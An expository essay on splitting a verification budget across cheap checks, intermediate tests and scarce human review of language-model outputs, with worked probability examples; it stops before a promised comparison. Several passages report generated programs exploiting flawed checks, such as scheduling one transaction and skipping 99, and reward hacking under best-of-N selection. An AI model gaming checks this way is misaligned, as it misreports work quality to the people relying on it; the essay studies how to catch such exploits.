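# Allocating a verification budget across stages when final checks are scarce

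## Staged checking and the terms used to describe it

Staged checking is a way of selecting from a large pool when the most trustworthy test is too slow or too expensive to run on everything. A quick, imperfect test removes most of the pool, then slower and better tests check what remains. Drug chemists have long screened molecules this way, and systems built on language models now do the same with the programs, proofs, answers and bug reports they produce. *Epistemic Throughput* (2026) describes the same arrangement in retrieval and fact checking, where a search turns up many plausible sources and a reader can cross-check only a few.

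Suppose a software team asks a language model for programs to solve a scheduling problem and gets 10,000. Running a one-second test on every program takes one machine just under three hours. The team also has an hour-long test on realistic workloads, but running it on all 10,000 would take the machine more than a year, so only 200 programs get it. One engineer has time to read 20 programs closely before the team uses any of them.

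Each of the 10,000 programs is a *candidate*, a generated output that the team might select. The one-second test is the *cheap check*, which is imperfect but fast enough to run on all or most candidates. Some papers call it the weak verifier or the proxy. The engineer's reading is the *final check*, the most trusted and most expensive test available, which some papers call the strong verifier. The 20 programs that reach the engineer are the *finalists*, and the hour-long test is an intermediate stage between the cheap check and the final check. A *stage threshold* is the score that a program must reach at one stage to go on to the next. The team can set that score in advance and keep every program that reaches it, or it can keep the top 200 programs, which makes the 200th-best score the threshold. *Verification capacity* is the number of final checks that the team can do in a given time or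 budget, here 20.

The final check can err too. De Moura recalls in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* that the Heartbleed bug in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, survived two years of code review. De Moura works on Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and would like proof to replace much of that review. But a proof shows only that a program meets its written specification, and people can write the wrong specification. So mistakes are possible at every stage. A *false acceptance* is a candidate that the check passes but a perfect check would reject, and a *false rejection* is the reverse. The *precision* of a check is the share of the candidates it passes that are good.

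An *exploit* is a candidate that scores well through a flaw in the check, without having the quality the check is meant to measure. An example is a program that recognises the test inputs and returns memorised answers. *Exploit leakage* means exploits that the team finally accepts, either because the engineer missed them or because nobody read them.

### How a good test produces poor finalists

Suppose that 1% of the 10,000 programs are good, and that the one-second test passes 90% of good programs and 5% of bad ones. Most people would call that a decent test. It passes 90 of the 100 good programs. It also passes 495 of the 9,900 bad ones. Bayes' rule, which turns "how often do good programs pass?" into "how often are passing programs good?", gives

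$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.01 \times 0.90}{0.01 \times 0.90 + 0.99 \times 0.05} \approx 0.154.$$

About 15% of the programs that pass are good. Bad programs outnumbered good ones 99 to 1 at the start, so even though only a small fraction of them pass, they make up the other 85%.

Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, write the same relation from the reviewer's side. Let $p$ be the share of valid candidates, FNR the share of valid ones that the check wrongly rejects, and TNR the share of invalid ones that it rightly rejects. The number of candidates that a reviewer must read for each valid one is then

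$$1 + \frac{(1-p)(1-\text{TNR})}{p\,(1-\text{FNR})},$$

which comes to 6.5 in the example. The formula also shows where improvement pays. If the team halves the false acceptances, from 5% of bad programs to 2.5%, the engineer reads 3.75 programs for each good one. If the team instead removes false rejections altogether, the figure only falls to 5.95. When good candidates are rare, nearly everything depends on how the check treats bad ones.

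Plain accuracy hides this. The one-second test gives the right verdict on about 95% of programs, but a test that rejected every program would be right on 99%. Nie and colleagues make the same objection to using accuracy in any field where valid solutions are scarce.

A false acceptance rate of 5% is also optimistic for hard material. Nie and colleagues tried automated checks on a set of research-level mathematical proofs, using fairly weak models to imitate problems beyond the checker's ability. They allowed the checks to reject at most 5% of the valid proofs. Under that limit, sixteen votes from the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b rejected only 35.9% of the invalid proofs. Their own method, which has a model propose specific errors and then judges each one separately, rejected 58.0%. If 1% of proofs were valid, there would be roughly 68 readings for each valid proof found with voting, and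 45 with their method.

### Honest errors and exploits

A bad program can pass the quick check by luck. For example, if the machine happens to be idle during the program's one-second test, the program will look faster than it is. This kind of error is random noise in the score. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) models the score as true quality plus normally distributed noise, with a selector that keeps everything above a cut-off. Whatever clears a high cut-off tends to have both high quality and good luck, so its true quality will predictably fall short of its score, whichever imperfect measure is used.

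The team can correct for this overestimate. *Embedded Agency* (2019) recommends a Bayes estimate, which pulls each score back towards the average. If true quality and noise vary equally, and the average program scores 50, the best estimate for a program that scored 90 is 70. The correction moves every score the same fraction of the way to the average, so the ranking doesn't change. It tells the team how good its finalists are likely to be, but to choose better finalists, the team has to measure again. A second run helps because the noise is fresh each time.

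An exploit gets the same high score every time it is evaluated. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear case from a comparison of methods of evolutionary search, in which a language model repeatedly edits the best programs found so far. One task was to schedule batches of 100 transactions so that they finish quickly. The validity check confirmed that a schedule listed no transaction twice, but not that it listed all of them. Two of one method's forty runs found this gap and produced programs that scheduled a single transaction, skipped the other 99, and scored about four times as high as any earlier result. Another method's best program exploited the gap less blatantly, dropping about 45 transactions from one batch and completing the other two batches.

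Once an evolutionary search finds such a flaw, many of its later programs repeat it. The search chooses the next programs to edit by score, so an exploit with an inflated score becomes the parent of many others. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes this risk as serious enough to make the rest of the search meaningless. In the worst scheduling run in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit. An engineer given the top 20 programs from that run would have reviewed the same exploit 20 times.

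Exploits therefore call for a check with different blind spots from the scorer's. In a second task, on the cost of sending data across a network, the scorer computed the cost from figures that the program itself supplied. Re-running the program reproduced the same false cost, and only a comparison with the real network exposed it. Such a check does not have to be run often. For the scheduling task, Oved and colleagues re-ran a program and counted its transactions only when it was about to take the lead. This took about six re-runs per search, whereas checking every program would have taken two hundred.

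The Bayes calculation therefore holds only if 5% of bad programs still pass, a rate the team would have measured on ordinary programs. Once a search has learned from the scores, its programs are no longer ordinary, and the old rate may be far too low. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish this kind of failure from noise. In their account, selection can push candidates into a region where the score and the goal are no longer correlated, or someone can act on the score directly. An exploit requires no intent from the program or the model, only a flaw and a search that rewards programs that happen to hit it.

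### Two acceptance policies

The damage an exploit can do depends on what the team requires before accepting a candidate. Under one policy, the team accepts nothing without a final check. Nie and colleagues assume this policy throughout. Their automated verifier can discard a candidate, but every candidate it passes still goes to a human expert. Under the other policy, the team puts some candidates into use based on the preliminary score alone.

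The difference is easier to see without the hour-long test. The one-second test has passed 585 programs, and the engineer reads 20 of them, picked at random. About three are good. If the engineer makes no mistakes, the team gets three good programs and no bad ones under the strict policy, but about 87 good programs go unread. If the team also accepts the 565 unread programs, it gains those 87 but also gets about 478 bad ones. The better choice depends on how much harm a bad program does. For a throwaway script, accepting the unread programs may well be better.

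Some teams ship code that no person has read, and not only for scripts. In February 2026 StrongDM, a company that sells access-management and security software, published an account of what it calls a Software Factory. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) describes the system. Software agents write, test and ship the code, while people write the specifications, curate the test scenarios and watch the scores, but do not read the code. De Moura quotes the programmer Andrej Karpathy describing an informal version, in which he accepts every change a model proposes and no longer reads them. Karpathy later set out a more careful routine for code he cares about.

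Generating more solutions does not make the looser policy more reliable. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied systems that keep generating solutions until one passes the tests. More attempts make a pass more likely, but they do not change the chance that a passing solution is wrong. In the running example, that chance is 85% whether the model needed ten attempts or ten thousand. When the researchers penalized wrong answers, the best number of attempts in their experiments was often below ten.

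Under the strict policy, an exploit leaks only if the final check also misses it. Even an exploit that the final check catches takes a place among the finalists, and the scheduling run shows that exploits can take all the places. A system can also apply the strict policy to its final output and the looser one to its intermediate steps. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) discusses agents that build long proofs from a shared store of intermediate results, or lemmas. If a weak verifier lets false lemmas into the store, they accumulate and later steps depend on them long before any expert sees the finished proof.

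### Three decisions

Anyone who runs such a pipeline has to decide how many finalists to check, where to set the threshold at each stage, and what to do when candidates arrive faster than anyone can check them.

Choosing the number of finalists is hard because each additional one takes the engineer as much time as the last and, if the ranking is informative, is less likely to be good. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical study of AI-driven discovery, concludes that no universal formula can divide a budget between generating and verifying. The best split depends on how quickly the chance of being valid falls with rank, and that relation can change as the pool grows.

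The threshold at each stage determines how many candidates reach the next. In the example, 585 programs pass the one-second test but the hour-long test can be run on only 200, so the team must raise the first threshold. Doing so will reject good programs along with bad ones, and later stages cannot recover them. Nie and colleagues propose fixing the share of valid candidates that one is willing to lose, then rejecting as many invalid ones as possible within that limit. They add that moving a threshold only trades one kind of error for the other, so reducing both requires a better check.

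The third decision arises when the pool refills. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) defines verification pressure as the rate at which claims arrive, times the effort needed to check one, divided by checking capacity. Above a pressure of 1, the share of claims that get checked is 1 divided by the pressure. If 585 programs pass every day and the engineer reads 20 a day, the pressure is about 29, and the engineer reads about one program in 29. After a five-day week, 2,825 are unread. The formula treats the choice of what to read as random. A team that reads the top scores first will do better than random if the scores reflect program quality, and possibly much worse if exploits rank highest.

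Automation relieves some of this. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) splits checking into a part that machines can scale and a part that needs people. If machines can do 20% of it and people can cover half of the rest, the checked share is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. That figure measures capacity, not how much of the unchecked 40% is wrong.

The team can let the queue grow, discard the overflow, raise the thresholds, generate less, or accept some programs unread. It can also check each item less thoroughly, which is easy to do without noticing. Bańka (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, considers a reviewer who can check only a fixed number of claims in a document. A reviewer who checks five claims at random will miss a single false one half the time if the document has ten claims, and 95% of the time if it has a hundred. The longer document passes more easily, and its pass is weaker evidence.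 Bańka found this pattern in experiments on two fact-checking datasets and derived the smallest number of checks that keeps a pass at a chosen level of reliability.

A backlog of this kind used to correct itself, because candidates took work to produce and the people who made them could often check them. Language models have broken the link between producing candidates and being able to check them. In the experiments of Oved and colleagues, one independently sampled program took between about 4,000 and 6,000 tokens, the word fragments by which providers meter a model's work. Producing another 10,000 programs therefore requires more computing time but no more human work, while the engineer still reads 20. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero* reports that Tao, a mathematician, sees the bottleneck in his field moving to verification for the same reason.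 CNA's *From solving to 'digesting'*, a commentary by a professor of mathematics, reports that OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers with results from an internal model and has already retracted some of them over mistakes. It adds that a month later, in November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic claimed a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, developed with the model Claude and roughly 250,000 pages long. One reader would need nearly fourteen years to get through it at fifty pages a day.

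## How many finalists to check as the pool of candidates grows

The engineer in the running example can read 20 programs, but the team can choose how many to generate before it picks those 20. A larger pool contains better programs but also more that only look better, so the finalists may not improve. *NOVA* calculates the resources needed to generate and check programs but doesn't model the ranking. Two simple models of the ranking, one with ordinary noise and one with exploits, lead to opposite recommendations about pool size.

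### Costs and false acceptances in NOVA

*NOVA* describes a loop. In each round a model generates a batch of candidates, a verifier accepts or rejects every one of them, the accepted ones go into a store, and the developers retrain the model on the store. Only valid candidates that the store does not already hold count as discoveries. Let $M$ be the probability that a generated candidate is valid and new, $U$ the probability that it is invalid, $q$ the verifier's chance of accepting a valid candidate, and $\delta$ its chance of accepting an invalid one. If repeats within a batch are rare, the number of invalid acceptances for each new discovery is about

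$$\frac{\delta U}{qM}.$$

In the running example, where 1% of programs are good, the ratio for the one-second test is 5.5, which is the earlier Bayes calculation in another form. What *NOVA* adds is that $M$ shrinks as the loop runs. Once the easy discoveries are in the store and only 0.1% of candidates are both valid and new, the same verifier lets in 55 invalid candidates for each discovery. To keep the invalid share of new acceptances at or below $f$, the verifier needs

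$$\delta \le \frac{qMf}{U(1-f)}.$$

For $f$ = 10%, that means a false acceptance rate of about 0.1% at the start and 0.01% later. *NOVA* calls this the contamination trap. Retraining can make it worse, since a model trained on a falsely accepted candidate may produce more like it.

Next come prices. If a candidate costs $c$ to generate and $\tau$ to verify, and the team verifies everything it generates, a budget $B$ pays for a batch of

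$$N^* = \left\lfloor \frac{B}{c+\tau} \right\rfloor.$$

Suppose generating a candidate costs one cent, a final check costs ten dollars, and the team has 1,000 dollars. It can afford to generate and check 99 candidates and should expect 0.89 discoveries. Free generation would raise the batch to 100, while halving the price of a check would raise it to 199. *NOVA* calls this the verification-dominated regime. When the cost of a check $\tau$ is much larger than the cost of generation $c$, a budget $B$ covers roughly $B/\tau$ candidates, and cheaper generation barely increases that number.

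A team can also put more effort into each check to make it more reliable. *NOVA* assumes that the false acceptance rate falls as a power of the effort, and finds that the best effort per check rises as discoveries get rarer. If doubling the effort halves the rate, a tenfold drop in $M$ calls for about three times the effort per check. But the derivation assumes that checking takes far fewer resources than generating. The reverse is true here, so at most the result shows that effort per check should rise as discoveries get rarer, not by how much.

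All of this assumes that the team verifies every candidate. It could instead spend 100 dollars on generating 10,000 candidates and the other 900 on 90 final checks. If it picks the 90 at random, it should expect 0.81 discoveries, slightly fewer than before. If it picks them from the programs that passed the one-second test, about 15% of which are good, it should expect 12.5. The test alone makes the yield fifteen times higher on the same budget. This is why *NOVA* concludes that the best split depends on the ranking.

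### A ranking with ordinary noise

A candidate is honest if its score contains ordinary error but no exploit. Suppose all candidates are honest, and their true values and scores on the initial check (the proxy scores) are normally distributed with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and correlation $r$. The team generates $N$ candidates, runs the final check on the $K$ with the highest proxy scores, and keeps the best. For now, assume the final check measures true value exactly.

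A finalist's true value is then $r$ times its proxy score, plus a part that the score cannot predict, with standard deviation $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. The expected true value of the candidate the team keeps is roughly

$$r\,\bar{s}_K + \sqrt{1-r^2}\;\kappa_K,$$

where $\bar{s}_K$ is the mean proxy score of the top $K$ and $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ independent standard normal draws. Adding finalists lowers $\bar{s}_K$, because the team reaches further down the list, and raises $\kappa_K$, because the final check has more to choose from.

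Take $N$ = 1,000 and $r$ = 0.7. A team that simply trusts the top score gets a candidate 2.27 standard deviations above average. With five finalists it gets 2.83, with ten 2.95, and with twenty 3.02. Checking all 1,000 would yield 3.24. So ten checks close about 70% of the gap between trusting the proxy and checking everything, and the next ten add 0.07. (The formula ignores differences in proxy score among the finalists. Including them lifts the figure for ten to about 3.0. The approximation gets worse as $K$ approaches $N$ and should only be used when the finalists are a small part of the pool.)

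Returns to pool size diminish too, but more slowly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives the standard bound that the expected maximum of $N$ standard normal draws is at most $\sqrt{2\ln N}$, and approaches that value as $N$ grows. Each tenfold increase in the pool therefore adds a modest amount. With ten finalists, a pool of 10,000 yields 3.44 and a pool of 100,000 yields 3.86.

At the prices above, ten more checks cost 100 dollars and improve the result by 0.07, while another 9,000 candidates cost 90 dollars and improve it by about 0.5. If ordinary noise were the only problem, a team with ten finalists should spend its next dollar on generating more candidates.

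### The winner's inflated score

The top-scoring candidate is usually worse than its score suggests, like the program that scored 90 in the earlier example. If the score is true value plus independent noise, a correlation of 0.7 between score and true value means that true value and noise vary about equally, as in that example, since $r^2$ = 0.49. Measured in standard deviations of true value, the top score among 1,000 candidates is 4.63 above average, but that candidate's true value is only 2.27 above average.

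Statisticians call this the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse. It is also the mildest form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people select on it. Manheim and Garrabrant call this form regressional, after regression to the mean.

*Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomized experiments, points out that people use the term for different quantities. One is the gap between the winner's estimated value and its true value, here 2.36. Another is the gap between that estimate and the true value of the best option, here 1.39. More final checks can recover a separate quantity, the 0.97 that the team loses by picking the wrong candidate.

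Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect in language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round the model proposes four rewrites, and the loop keeps the best if it beats the current instruction on a small test set. Their formula for the expected overstatement of the top-scoring rewrite is

$$(1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, $h^2$ is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and $K$ is the number of candidates scored. The numbers in the example above give 0.51 × 1.43 × 3.24 = 2.36, the same gap as before.

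The loops reuse one test set for many rounds. Their final scores exceeded accuracy on separate questions by 13 to 20 percentage points when the test set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. Hu and Tang also tried stricter acceptance rules, but none reliably improved the end result. Rescoring the first and last instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias in the reported gain, though individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

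A final check on fresh evidence corrects the inflated proxy scores. But if that check is also noisy, picking the best of 20 results inflates the winner's score again, though by less. A team that wants to publish a figure for its winner should measure the winner once more.

### Exploits that outrank every honest candidate

Now suppose that a share $e$ of all candidates are exploits and that every exploit outscores every honest candidate. A pool of $N$ then contains about $eN$ exploits, and they take the first $eN$ ranks. With $K$ finalists, the number of places left for honest candidates is

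$$\max(0,\;K-eN),$$

so honest candidates reach the final check only if $K > eN$.

With $K$ = 20 finalists and an exploit rate of $e$ = 0.1%, a pool of 1,000 contains one exploit on average, which leaves 19 places for honest candidates. A pool of 10,000 leaves 10, and a pool of 100,000 leaves none. On average, exploits fill every place once the pool reaches $N = K/e$, or 20,000 candidates, though a pool of that size will have fewer than 20 exploits a little under half the time. The generator and the earlier check are the same for all these pools. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the underlying point that whether selecting the best of $n$ outputs finds a rare exploit depends on how often the model produces one and on the number of draws.

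If the final check misses 10% of the exploits among the finalists, the expected leakage is 0.1 exploits from the pool of 1,000, 1 from the pool of 10,000 and 2 from the pool of 100,000. A larger pool cannot raise it above 2, because only 20 candidates get a final check, unless the team also accepts unchecked candidates. But in the pool of 100,000, every candidate the team accepts is an exploit.

Exploits that displace honest finalists do little damage at first. When the two models are combined, with $r$ = 0.7 among honest candidates, the best honest finalist from a pool of 1,000 is worth about 3.0. From a pool of 10,000 it is worth 3.44, which is close to the best this team can do, even though exploits now hold half the places. The ten remaining honest finalists come from a larger pool, and the ten lost would have added little. At 19,000 candidates only one honest place is left and the value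 drops to about 2.8, and by 20,000 there is typically no honest finalist. A team that watches only its best result would see it improve steadily over most of this range before it collapses.

In drug discovery, chemists use docking programs to estimate how well each molecule in a huge virtual library fits a target protein, then make and test a few of the best. In *Modeling the expansion of virtual screening libraries*, Lyu, Irwin and Shoichet (2023) docked 1.3 billion molecules against one receptor. More than 98% of the top 100 had an incorrect tautomer, meaning the program had put hydrogen atoms in the wrong places. Past the top 100,000, such artifacts had almost disappeared. Lyu and colleagues illustrate the general problem with an artifact rate of 0.001% and a budget of 100 tests. At that rate, a library of one million molecules contains 10 artifacts, and a library of one billion contains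 10,000. By the condition above, the limit for that budget is 10 million molecules.

To keep $h$ honest finalists, a team needs $K = h + eN$ final checks. In the example, keeping ten honest finalists from a pool of 100,000 would take 110 checks. Because 100 of those checks would go to exploits, most teams would prefer to handle exploits another way.

### Three remedies on the same numbers

The table gives the number of honest finalists out of 20 for each of three remedies, with expected leakage in brackets. The calculations use the same assumptions as before: exploits make up 0.1% of the pool, and the final check misses 10% of them.

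| Choice of finalists | Pool of 1,000 | Pool of 10,000 | Pool of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20 by score | 19 (0.1) | 10 (1) | 0 (2) |
| Top 20 after a filter that removes 90% of exploits | 19.9 (0.01) | 19 (0.1) | 10 (1) |
| Top 10, plus 10 at random from ranks 101 to 1,000 | 19 (0.1) | 10 (1) | 10 (1) |
| One from each group of similar candidates, with exploits in at most five groups | 19 (0.1) | 15 (0.5) | 15 (0.5) |

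The filter cuts the exploit rate to 0.01%, which raises the limit from 20,000 candidates to 200,000. That is a large gain for what might be a few lines of code, but with a pool of a million, exploits would fill every finalist place again.

The leakage figures for the filter also assume that it and the final check make unrelated mistakes. Suppose instead that both miss the same exploits. In the pool of 100,000, the final check would miss 10 of the 100 exploits. Without the filter, all 100 compete for 20 places, and on average two of those 10 become finalists and pass. The filter removes the 90 that the final check would have caught, so all 10 of the others become finalists and pass. The filter therefore raises leakage from 2 to 10 instead of lowering it. *NOVA* lists correlated errors among the things its model does not capture.

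Reserving places for lower-ranked candidates helps only when exploits have filled the top ranks. In the pool of 100,000, it raises the number of honest finalists from zero to ten. The best of them is worth about 3.0, roughly what ten finalists from an exploit-free pool of 1,000 would give, so the team loses the benefit of the extra 99,000 candidates. In the pool of 10,000, reserving places lowers the expected value of the best finalist from 3.44 to about 2.3. There are ten honest finalists either way, but the plain top 20 includes the ten highest-scoring honest candidates, while the reserved places go to weaker ones.

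Lyu and colleagues simulated a wider spread, taking 20 molecules from each of five rank ranges that together covered the top million. In the larger libraries, this reduced the share of artifacts among the 100 picks from 100% to between 25% and 50%. The method suits docking because the top million of a billion molecules may have nearly equal scores, so picking from further down the list lowers the scores only slightly. It also doesn't require knowing what the artifacts are.

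Grouping works if the exploits are many copies of a few tricks. The number of tricks then replaces $eN$ in the condition, and it may hardly grow with the pool. But the copies are hard to recognise. In the scheduling run described earlier, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used one exploit. Comparing their text could have left 69 groups, while comparing what they did, such as how many transactions each one scheduled, would have shown what they shared. The team must also decide whether to apply the verdict on a group's representative to the whole group. Doing so after a failure saves a lot of work, but doing so after a pass brings leakage in the pool of 100,000 back up to 10.

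### Which model fits a given pool

The collapse depends heavily on the assumption that exploits outscore everything. If each exploit instead scored exactly 3 standard deviations above the honest average, about 0.135% of honest candidates would score higher, or one or two in a pool of 1,000 and 135 in a pool of 100,000. Honest candidates would then take all 20 places in the larger pool, so generating more candidates would keep these exploits from reaching the engineer.

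It is reasonable to assume a constant exploit rate $e$ for independent samples from a fixed model. But a search that learns from its scores can raise $e$ as it runs, and then the limit comes sooner than a pilot run would suggest.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, give a general treatment for the case of a single finalist. Let $Q(u)$ be the average true value of candidates whose score beats a fraction $u$ of the pool. This is the relation between rank and validity that *NOVA* left open. The expected true value of the top-scoring candidate out of $N$ is

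$$V(N)=\int_0^1 Q(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du.$$

The factor $Nu^{N-1}$ puts nearly all the weight on the highest scores. At $N$ = 64, about half the weight lies above the 99th percentile. If $Q$ keeps rising up to the highest score, a larger pool never hurts on average, so $V$ can start to fall only if $Q$ does.

Whether $Q$ starts to fall depends on how often very large errors occur. Gui and colleagues assume that a candidate's true value has an upper limit and that the noise does not depend on that value. With normal noise, an extreme score is hard to explain by luck alone, so $V$ keeps rising. With Laplace noise, in which large errors are more common, $V$ levels off. With heavy-tailed noise, extreme scores are almost all luck, and the winner from a very large pool is no better than a candidate picked at random. If the noise is instead largest for the worst candidates, even normal noise can make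 the winner worse than a random pick. Selection can fail this way even when the scorer ranks candidates well overall. In one simulation where it did, the scorer's rank accuracy was 0.83.

Such failures were rare in real data. In tests of 13 reward models (models trained to score answers) on five tasks, with 32 answers to each question, the top eighth of answers by score were worse than average in 6 of the 65 combinations, all in code generation. One of these reward models did best when choosing between two programs, and its choices were correct 5.9 percentage points less often when it chose among 32. Three others did worse than random selection even when choosing between two programs, and the losses reached 17 points. Limiting the pool size, with the limit chosen on one half of the data and tested on the other, gained 9.2 points in the six bad combinations and under 1 point across all 65.

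This supports the noise model as a default for small pools outside programming. It is weak evidence about rare exploits, since an exploit present in 0.1% of candidates would appear in only about 3% of pools of 32. Gui and colleagues prove a bound showing that a flaw confined to the top fraction $\delta$ of scores has little influence until the pool size $N$ approaches $1/\delta$. They warn against extrapolating a rising curve beyond the largest pool tested.

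Reversals can also come early as the pool grows. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studied models that control robots. A verifier predicts the outcome of each proposed action and picks the most promising one. In one example, as the number of proposals grew from 5 to 50, the predicted reward of the chosen action kept rising while its reward in an accurate simulator fell.

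Very large pools have nonetheless given better results in docking. *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands* compared libraries of 7 million and 2.6 billion molecules and found more potent compounds with the larger one, although the chemists had tested only 34 molecules from the smaller. *The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* reports that hit rates doubled when the library grew from 99 million to 1.7 billion molecules. The chemists in that study tested 1,521 molecules from the larger library and 44 from the smaller. When they drew smaller samples from the 1,521, the hit rate stabilized only once a sample contained several hundred molecules.

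Twenty final checks are far too few to tell whether a larger pool has raised the share of good finalists. If 15% of finalists are good, the engineer will find three on average, with a standard deviation of 1.6. Exploits are easier to count because they rank at the top. If four of the 20 finalists are exploits and they outrank everything else, the pool probably holds about four, and it can grow to two or three times its size before exploits take half of the 20 places. If all 20 are exploits, the pool holds at least 20, and the engineer has to sample further down the ranking to find where they stop.

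## Whether a second screening stage improves the final selection

An extra screening stage can make the final selection worse, even if the new test is free and more accurate than the old one. Lagziel and Lehrer (2022) prove this in *Dynamic screening*, a theoretical economics paper. In the running example, the extra stage is the hour-long test, which is more accurate than the one-second test and comes between it and the engineer's reading.

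### A more accurate test that lowers the average

Suppose that candidates have true values between 0 and 1, all equally common. The first test reports the true value plus an error that is equally likely to fall anywhere between −0.25 and 0.25. The team can accept only 5% of candidates, so it accepts the 5% with the highest scores. If $a$ is the lowest true value that can reach the threshold with the luckiest possible error, a candidate of value $v$ above $a$ passes with probability $(v-a)/0.5$. The accepted share is then

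$$\int_a^1 \frac{v-a}{0.5}\,dv = (1-a)^2.$$

Setting this equal to 0.05 gives $a$ = 0.776 and a threshold of 1.026. The accepted candidates have a mean true value of $1-(1-a)/3$, which is 0.9255.

Now the team adds a second test, with errors between −0.2 and 0.2. It sends the top 10% from the first test to the second and keeps the better half, again accepting 5% overall. The first threshold drops to 0.934, and the second is 0.895. The mean true value of the accepted candidates is now 0.9224, very slightly lower than with the first test alone, even though the team tested a tenth of its candidates a second time.

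The chance that a candidate is accepted changes as follows.

| True value | First test only | Both tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0% | 1.8% |
| 0.80 | 4.7% | 6.1% |
| 0.85 | 14.7% | 12.9% |
| 0.90 | 24.7% | 22.2% |
| 0.95 | 34.7% | 34.0% |
| 1.00 | 44.7% | 48.3% |

Adding a second test helps the very best candidates and the mediocre ones, at the expense of the good candidates in between. With one test, a candidate worth 0.75 can never be accepted, because even the largest possible error leaves it below the threshold of 1.026. With two tests, the first threshold is lower, so some of these mediocre candidates pass it. The second test can't reliably remove them, because its errors span 0.4, while the candidates it receives all lie between 0.684 and 1, a range of 0.316.

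If the number of final selections stays fixed, a team can't add a stage that rejects anyone without loosening an earlier one. Lagziel and Lehrer call this self-induced slack.

### How the result depends on selectivity

The loss grows when the team accepts fewer candidates. If it accepts 3% and sends 6% to the second test, the mean falls from 0.942 with one stage to 0.935 with two. One stage now also has first-order stochastic dominance over two, meaning that for any level of true value, the share of accepted candidates above it is at least as large with one stage as with two. Even the worst candidate that reaches the second test passes it about 9% of the time.

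The paper's first theorem shows that, for a wide range of distributions, one stage dominates two whenever the accepted share is small enough, if both tests have the same error distribution and use the same threshold. Two further results allow different thresholds and different tests, provided that the second stage neither passes nearly everything nor does nearly all the rejecting. Even if the second test is very accurate, any fixed amount of error is enough for one stage to dominate once the accepted share is low enough.

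In the example, a second test that keeps half of the candidates it receives helps only if its largest error is below about 0.8 times the square root of the share finally accepted. When the team accepts 5%, that limit is 0.179, so a test with errors up to 0.2 is slightly too inaccurate to help. Even a test with errors up to 0.05, five times as accurate as the first-stage test, makes the selection worse once the team accepts less than about 0.4%. By then every candidate that reaches the second test is worth at least 0.91, so there is little difference in value left for it to detect.

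Two stages select better than one when the team accepts most candidates. If the team keeps 80%, the mean of the selected candidates is 0.588 with one test, compared with 0.600 for perfect selection. If the first test removes the bottom 10% and the second removes the same number, the mean rises to 0.594, which closes about half the gap.

Lagziel and Lehrer also prove that many lenient stages approach perfect selection, even if every stage repeats the same noisy test, as long as each run has a fresh error. In the 5% example, a single test gives a mean of 0.9255. Requiring candidates to clear one common threshold on every run of the first test gives 0.916 with two runs, 0.920 with three, 0.927 with four and 0.958 with ten, and the limit is 0.975. A team that gave up after a second run made the selection worse would therefore miss the improvement that begins with the fourth.

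The theorems do not imply that the software team should drop its hour-long test. They assume a graded score and values spread continuously up to a maximum, so raising the first threshold is always a serious alternative to a second stage. In the running example, a program is either good or bad, and the one-second test only passes or fails it. The team therefore cannot tell the 585 passing programs apart or set a stricter threshold.

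Suppose the hour-long test also passes 90% of good programs and 5% of bad ones, with errors unrelated to those of the first. Of 200 programs that pass the first test, about 36 would pass the second, and 77% of those would be good. The engineer would then find about 15 good programs among the 20, instead of three. The second stage is valuable here because so many of the programs that pass the first test are bad.

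### Keeping the first score

In the two-stage design, the team uses the first score only to choose which candidates take the second test. For example, a candidate that scores 1.10 on the first test and 0.85 on the second fails the second threshold of 0.895. Yet the first score shows that its true value is at least 0.85, since no error exceeds 0.25. Together, the two scores place the value between 0.85 and 1, and the best estimate is the midpoint, 0.925.

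If the team ranks the same 10% of candidates by this best estimate and keeps the top half, the mean rises to 0.936. On average, this rule can't do worse than selecting on the first score alone or the second score alone. The expected mean true value of a group of accepted candidates equals the mean of their best estimates, so accepting the candidates with the highest estimates gives the highest expected mean for that number. This covers selection on the first score because the top 5% on that score are all among the 10% that the team tested twice.

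Lagziel and Lehrer's result is consistent with the well-known principle that an extra signal never harms a lone decision-maker, because their decision-maker gives up one signal to gain another. They nevertheless present the result as the opposite of that principle.

The guarantee holds only if the team knows roughly how large each test's errors are. With normally distributed errors, the best ranking uses a weighted average of the two scores, with each weight inversely proportional to the variance of that test's error. A badly chosen weight can lose the advantage. Exploits are a worse problem, because a program that cheated on the first test keeps part of its inflated score in any average. In the uniform example, a candidate's two scores never differ by more than 0.45 without cheating, so the team could examine any candidate with a larger gap separately.

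Geneticists reached the same conclusion about keeping early data. To find gene variants linked to a disease, they often test a very large number of variants in some of their volunteers, then follow up the most promising ones in the rest. *Joint analysis is more efficient than replication-based analysis* (2006) showed that analysing both sets of data together almost always detects more real associations than the usual practice of treating the follow-up as a replication and judging its data alone. The joint analysis does so despite needing a stricter significance level, because it reuses the data that picked the variants.

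The alternatives compare as follows in the 5% example.

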